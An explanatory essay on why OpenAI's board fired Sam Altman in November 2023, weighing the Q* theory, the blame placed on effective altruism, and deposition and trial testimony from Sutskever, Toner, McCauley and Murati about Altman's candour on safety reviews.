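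Progress in grade-school mathematics could raise fears for humanity because a language model that reliably worked through new problems would be doing something closer to reasoning than a calculator, which follows fixed rules that somebody has built into it. The language models of 2023 produced text by predicting likely next words, and their answers to the same question could vary widely. Variation is fine in an essay, which can be good in many ways, but a sum has only one right answer, and a problem with several steps goes wrong if any step does. Researchers hoped that the ability to solve such problems reliably would carry over to science. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, gave much the same explanation and called this ability a possible first step towards AGI.

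Outsiders tried to work out the method from the name. They thought "Q" might refer to Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The star suggested A*, a standard procedure for finding the best route through a network of possibilities. A system combining the two might search through possible steps towards a solution, having learned which are worth trying. This guess is sensible, but it is based only on the name.

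In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry and was meant to plan ahead, solve problems in several steps and do research on its own. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) cited this report and one from Bloomberg, which said OpenAI's leaders had just told staff they were "on the cusp" of systems with human-level problem-solving. If both reports are right, Q* was an early stage of OpenAI's work on reasoning, and the researchers who were excited about it in 2023 had good reason to be. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But the importance of the research doesn't show that Q* was an emergency in 2023, when two people who knew the project told The Atlantic they doubted it was impressive enough to inspire dread.

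### Sutskever's answer under oath

Sutskever explained himself in a deposition for Musk v. Altman on 1 October 2025. By his own account, he had mainly seen a collection of screenshots.

Sutskever had been discussing Altman with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims. He put together a 52-page memo with screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. When one of Musk's lawyers asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever said "Termination".

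He sent the memo only to those three directors, by disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent a similar memo about Brockman.

The lawyers took him through several of the memo's examples:

- Altman had told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.
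- He had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.
- Her brother Dario had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor rejected his conditions.
- He had retaliated subtly against Murati after she gave him critical feedback.

One example touched on safety. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the DSB, the deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had presented to the public on 6 November, so it was not a secret. The accusation was about whether Altman had told the truth, and Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

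When he explained the memo, he said nothing about Q* or any frightening discovery. A believer in the theory could answer that he was bound to keep OpenAI's secrets or wanted to protect his shares, since he still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. But he had written the memo two years earlier, for three people with the power to fire Altman, and had tried to make sure nobody else would read it. If he had known of a discovery that threatened humanity, he had every reason to tell them about it there.

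The timing does not fit the theory either. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so the idea was much older than whatever Altman saw "in the last couple weeks" before the summit. Removal had not been feasible, so he waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got after several directors left in quick succession. That explains why the firing came in 2023 without a breakthrough. According to Platformer's sources, once the directors knew they had a majority, they hurried to act before Altman found out.

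Sutskever gave much the same account at the trial on 11 May 2026. Reuters wrote that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. That goes a little further than his deposition, in which he said that even "planning" was the wrong word for most of that time. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner supported his account of how the decision began, saying in video testimony that a starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. She also said that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior".

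Sutskever knew his own motives firsthand and was clear about them in the deposition. His testimony is much less useful as proof that Altman lied, because he had relied heavily on one colleague, Murati. The memo said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to other people the memo named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

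### Kevin Scott's explanation

Kevin Scott of Microsoft gave a less flattering account of those motives in an email to Frank Shaw, the company's head of communications, with Nadella and others copied in. He sent it at 7:31 am on Sunday 19 November, while Altman was still out. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the opening from the court record. Scott thought Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over a variety of issues, and he named two, competition inside OpenAI for computing power and Altman's promotion of Pachocki.

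Scott was not on the board and took no part in its discussions. According to court filings reported by GeekWire, Murati called him and Nadella only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was told. That was more notice than the one minute Axios had reported, but not enough to learn much. Scott was also replying to a draft by Microsoft's public-relations staff, who needed a version of events for a company that wanted Altman back. But he was writing privately to colleagues, two days after the firing and long before there was a lawsuit. His account, which he called Microsoft's "best understanding", did not mention a dangerous discovery.

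The dispute over computing power could have been related to safety, because Sutskever's safety programme was supposed to get a fifth of the supply, but it would still have been an argument about budgets. The memo partly supports Scott's account of the tension over Pachocki. It has a section accusing Altman of "pitting Jakub against Ilya", so the matter clearly bothered Sutskever. Scott thought Sutskever resented Pachocki's promotion, while Sutskever said that Altman had told the two of them different things. Both accounts could be true. Pachocki resigned on the night Altman was fired.

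## The blame placed on effective altruism, and the directors' answer

Sutskever needed three other votes to remove Altman, and many people on X blamed effective altruism for those votes. They said directors attached to the movement had put a speculative fear of AI ahead of a successful company and everyone who stood to gain from its work.

### The charge

On Saturday afternoon, the day after the firing, Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that Andreessen also reposted a blunter thread that weekend. In it, Matt Parlmer, head of the Michigan company General Fabrication, told "doomer people" that they had wasted their one chance on a "ridiculous stunt" and that nobody would want them around for a long time. Someone posting as "Beff Jezos — e/acc" replied that this had always been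 their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." The investor David Sacks, an ally of Musk, wanted Altman reinstated, the directors replaced by "founders and investors who have skin in the game", and the nonprofit turned into an ordinary corporation.

None of these posts contained evidence about what the directors had been thinking. Readers were receptive to them partly because Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency fraudster, had already given effective altruism a bad reputation.

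Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture investor, made a better argument in an op-ed for The Information that was circulating by Monday 20 November. He wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have held back enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. This argument doesn't depend on the directors having acted in bad faith. If AI will do that much good, delaying it deprives people of those benefits, and a director who thinks only about the danger of moving too fast ignores that harm. Khosla also mocked Toner's job title at Georgetown as the kind that gives people a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs work.

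He had a lot of money at stake, and he was looking for ways to discredit the decision. That Monday he asked on X whether the directors had held a legal meeting and given proper notice of it (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). OpenAI's bylaws required neither a meeting nor notice. Three weeks later he was still talking about "misinformed board members applying the wrong religion" (Fortune, 2023). Reid Hoffman, another early investor and a former OpenAI director, was just as glad to have Altman back but called the firing simply "a failure of board governance".

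Commentators broadened the charge as they repeated it. Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, wrote that OpenAI was founded on the movement's principles, that its board consisted of enthusiasts for the movement, and that the directors could destroy the company if it strayed from those principles. But the board had included Altman and Brockman until the day of the firing, and the directors' duty was to OpenAI's own mission, which Altman had helped write into its structure.

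### Toner's connections and her paper

Toner, at least, had ties to effective altruism. She came across it as a student in Melbourne and later worked with GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz and Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to set up the research centre where she worked while on OpenAI's board. She joined the board in late 2021 after Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, invited her to take over his seat.

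Toner owed her seat to the husband of a competitor's co-founder, and it was fair to ask about that. The connection explains her appointment much better than her vote. Concern about AI risk was also not unusual at OpenAI, where Sutskever ran a research programme on it.

Toner's critics could point more specifically to *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she published with two co-authors in October 2023. It discusses "costly signals", actions that make a promise believable because the person making it would lose a lot by faking them. It lists criticisms of OpenAI over the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, from copyright to how easily users got around safety controls, and treats Anthropic's approach more favourably. Altman reportedly complained to her that the paper could cause problems because the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating how OpenAI collected data.

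Altman had a point, since a director can criticise the company in a board meeting and rarely does so in print while praising a rival. Sutskever agreed, calling Toner's article "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and had supported the idea at least once. Within weeks he and Toner voted together to fire Altman, which is hard to explain if the four directors were a faction with a shared creed.

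According to Toner, Altman's reaction to the paper did more damage than the paper itself. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had begun lying to other directors to get her removed. By then, she said, the directors were already talking seriously about firing him. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the interview at length.

McCauley supported this account under oath, agreeing that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. She knew firsthand what she had said about Toner, but she would have needed someone else to tell her what Altman claimed she had said.

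### "Consistent with the mission"

The critics' best evidence was a remark that the open letter had quoted without naming the speaker. In his deposition, Sutskever attributed it to Toner. He testified that OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

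In a December 2023 interview with the Wall Street Journal, summarised in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), she defended the view that even the company's destruction might fit the mission. She also said that an OpenAI lawyer had tried to intimidate her by telling her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once.

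Toner's remark was correct as a statement about the nonprofit's duties. The directors' job was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and a company's survival could work against that.

It was a much weaker defence of the directors' actions that weekend. OpenAI's collapse would serve the mission only if it left the world better off, and the most likely result was that hundreds of researchers would continue the same work at Microsoft, without a charity controlling them. Sutskever made roughly this distinction. He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would fit the mission, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

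Employees had just lost their chief executive without an explanation, and the remark also sounded to them as if Toner did not care what happened to them. It lent more support to the theory about effective altruism than anything Andreessen or Khosla wrote.

### The call with Anthropic

Sutskever also testified about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. He said it came up on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, but she told the other directors about it on a call, and they then spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei. The Amodeis' side was excited but also raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive.

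Toner disputed this on X after the deposition came out. She wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with Sutskever's memory of the others as supportive. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, which reproduces her post, credits Sutskever with identifying her as the person who suggested the merger, but he did not go that far in the transcript.

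Sutskever and Toner were both on the call but remember it differently. If Sutskever is right, his account gives some support to critics who suspect that Toner preferred Anthropic's way of doing things. But the approach he described came after Altman had gone, when the board was about to lose its interim chief executive and needed somebody to run the company. Neither he nor Toner has said that anyone planned a merger before the vote. On LessWrong, one reader of the transcript found most of it "interesting but unsurprising" and was more struck that Sutskever didn't know who was paying his lawyers.

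### D'Angelo and Moskovitz

People who suspected D'Angelo thought he had fired Altman because OpenAI had announced a competitor to Poe, Quora's chatbot app, on 6 November. The court record describes an earlier dispute about Poe. In a deposition quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner said that Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should step down.

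This surprised Toner, because the directors had recently agreed on a test under which a director would have to leave if closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Quora did not train any, and Poe ran on models from OpenAI and others. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo was causing confusion inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director. Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about that. Toner later learned that Altman had either not had the conversation or had only complained that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise the company more actively.

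If D'Angelo knew about the emails, he had a personal reason to resent Altman, so the people on X who distrusted him were closer to the truth on this point than they could have known. But the quarrel Toner described was about who would sit on the board, and it started seven months before the product launch that was supposed to have provoked D'Angelo.

The theory that Moskovitz was involved in the firing was weaker. Open Philanthropy connected him to Toner's former job, her research centre and Karnofsky, who had brought her onto the board. He denied any involvement, and these ties are not evidence of it, because a funder of that size has links to a large share of the people who work on AI policy.

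### What the directors said it was about

Toner first answered publicly on X, after she left the board. She wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In her interview with the Journal about a week later, she said the issue had been trust, not AI safety, but she still gave no examples. By then she had already acquired what Robison described as an unflattering reputation online.

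Toner gave the examples in the May 2024 podcast, after the investigation into the firing had closed. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, so no single incident seemed enough to act on, but eventually all four directors decided that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

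Her most quoted example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, for which the board got no warning. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. In her testimony, she said instead that she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. In both versions, the board found out by accident. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the whole board had raised concerns about it. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was hardly a neutral witness. But she was not one of the four directors who fired Altman, and nobody has called her an effective altruist in this affair.

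In the same month, Toner and McCauley argued in an Economist article that AI companies cannot regulate themselves. They wrote that OpenAI was the company most likely to have succeeded at it, and that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their argument was about who supervises the companies, which was also their stated reason for removing Altman. Readers who already suspected them of hostility to commercial AI would still have found some confirmation in the article.

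At the trial, jurors watched parts of McCauley's deposition. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. She had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

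In another part of the deposition, which Heath quotes, a lawyer put six incidents to McCauley one by one, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone out in India without a joint safety board's review.
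- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misrepresented what McCauley had said about Toner.
- He said falsely that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

The lawyer worded the list, and agreeing to a list is easier than producing one from memory. Even so, it contained far more information than the public had in November 2023. If the board's first statement had included any two of these items, it would have been much harder to say that the directors had no reasons.

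Toner also said in her deposition that the directors did not learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's start-up fund until D'Angelo asked questions, although Altman was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in the company. She said he had also proposed a campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd while expecting Hurd to return to the board, and had dropped the idea when she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. OpenAI's employees, who presumably knew nothing of this, suggested Hurd in their letter as one of two independent directors.

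### Murati and the safety review

The last of the six incidents is the best documented, because Murati was the person Altman spoke to. She testified that he had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO* that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth.

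Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to a quotation in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

Murati's own evidence is much better than Sutskever's memo, because she had heard both Altman and Kwon herself, whereas Sutskever had repeated her story without asking Kwon. Her evidence leaves some room for a misunderstanding between the two men, and it does not establish that anyone released the model without a review. But she had no obvious wish to help the directors, since she had fought to bring Altman back.

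She also said her issue with Altman was "about Sam creating chaos", not safety, which differed from the theory held by the directors' critics. She said he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

### OpenAI's side

WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found in 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI could fairly present this as support for keeping him. The finding is narrow, though, because conduct can justify firing a chief executive without requiring it, and the old directors had never claimed that they had no choice.

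McCauley was concerned that Bret Taylor, one of the new directors who commissioned the review, might not be impartial towards Altman. Altman had proposed him for the board before the crisis, and she recalled that Taylor may have mentioned how long he had known Altman and how many connections they had. When asked, Sutskever saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Larry Summers, but he said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its quality.

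Altman denied the accusations in court on 12 May 2026. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he deceived them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. His general denial is difficult to weigh against Murati's account of a particular conversation.

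OpenAI's lawyers did better when they attacked the directors' methods. When one of them, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever, he said that the process had been "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". Eddy also asked him about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and the Amodeis. Almost two years after the firing, OpenAI was using the accusation that e/acc accounts had made on X as part of its defence in federal court.

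### Whether safety and candour can be separated

Toner told the Journal that the firing was not about AI safety, and Shear had said much the same. Yet four of the six incidents McCauley confirmed concern safety reviews or safety expertise. People who blame effective altruism can reasonably ask whether the directors were really worried about safety and cited "candour" because it sounded more respectable.

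The dispute over new directors is the strongest evidence for those who blame effective altruism. According to Heath, the board had considered four AI safety specialists, among them Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, while Altman generally proposed people with more of a commercial start-up background. Toner said Altman had contributed significantly to the deadlock. The two sides disagreed about what kind of people should control OpenAI, and Altman could have held his position while being completely honest.

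In the other three incidents, by contrast, the directors objected that Altman had made untrue or incomplete statements about the reviews. Nobody has testified that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, or that the directors thought it was. Part-time directors who live elsewhere cannot test a model themselves, so they depend on what the chief executive tells them. If they can't believe him about whether a review took place, they can't supervise safety at all, even if the model turns out to be safe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this point at the trial as an expert on nonprofits. He said that if Altman had released the model without a review and lied about needing one, no board could accept it, even if the model was harmless. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and he was working from Molo's version of the facts, but his reasoning does not rely on effective altruism.

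Murati's position is harder for the directors to answer. She believed Altman had told her something false about a safety review, and she had supplied many of the screenshots. She still wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI would fall apart without him. She and Toner agreed about much of what Altman had done but disagreed about how much risk to the company was worth taking to remove him. Toner's background may well have influenced her on that question, as her remark about the mission suggests. It cannot explain the votes of Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, or of D'Angelo, whom the critics on X had accused of caring too much about his own company's profits.
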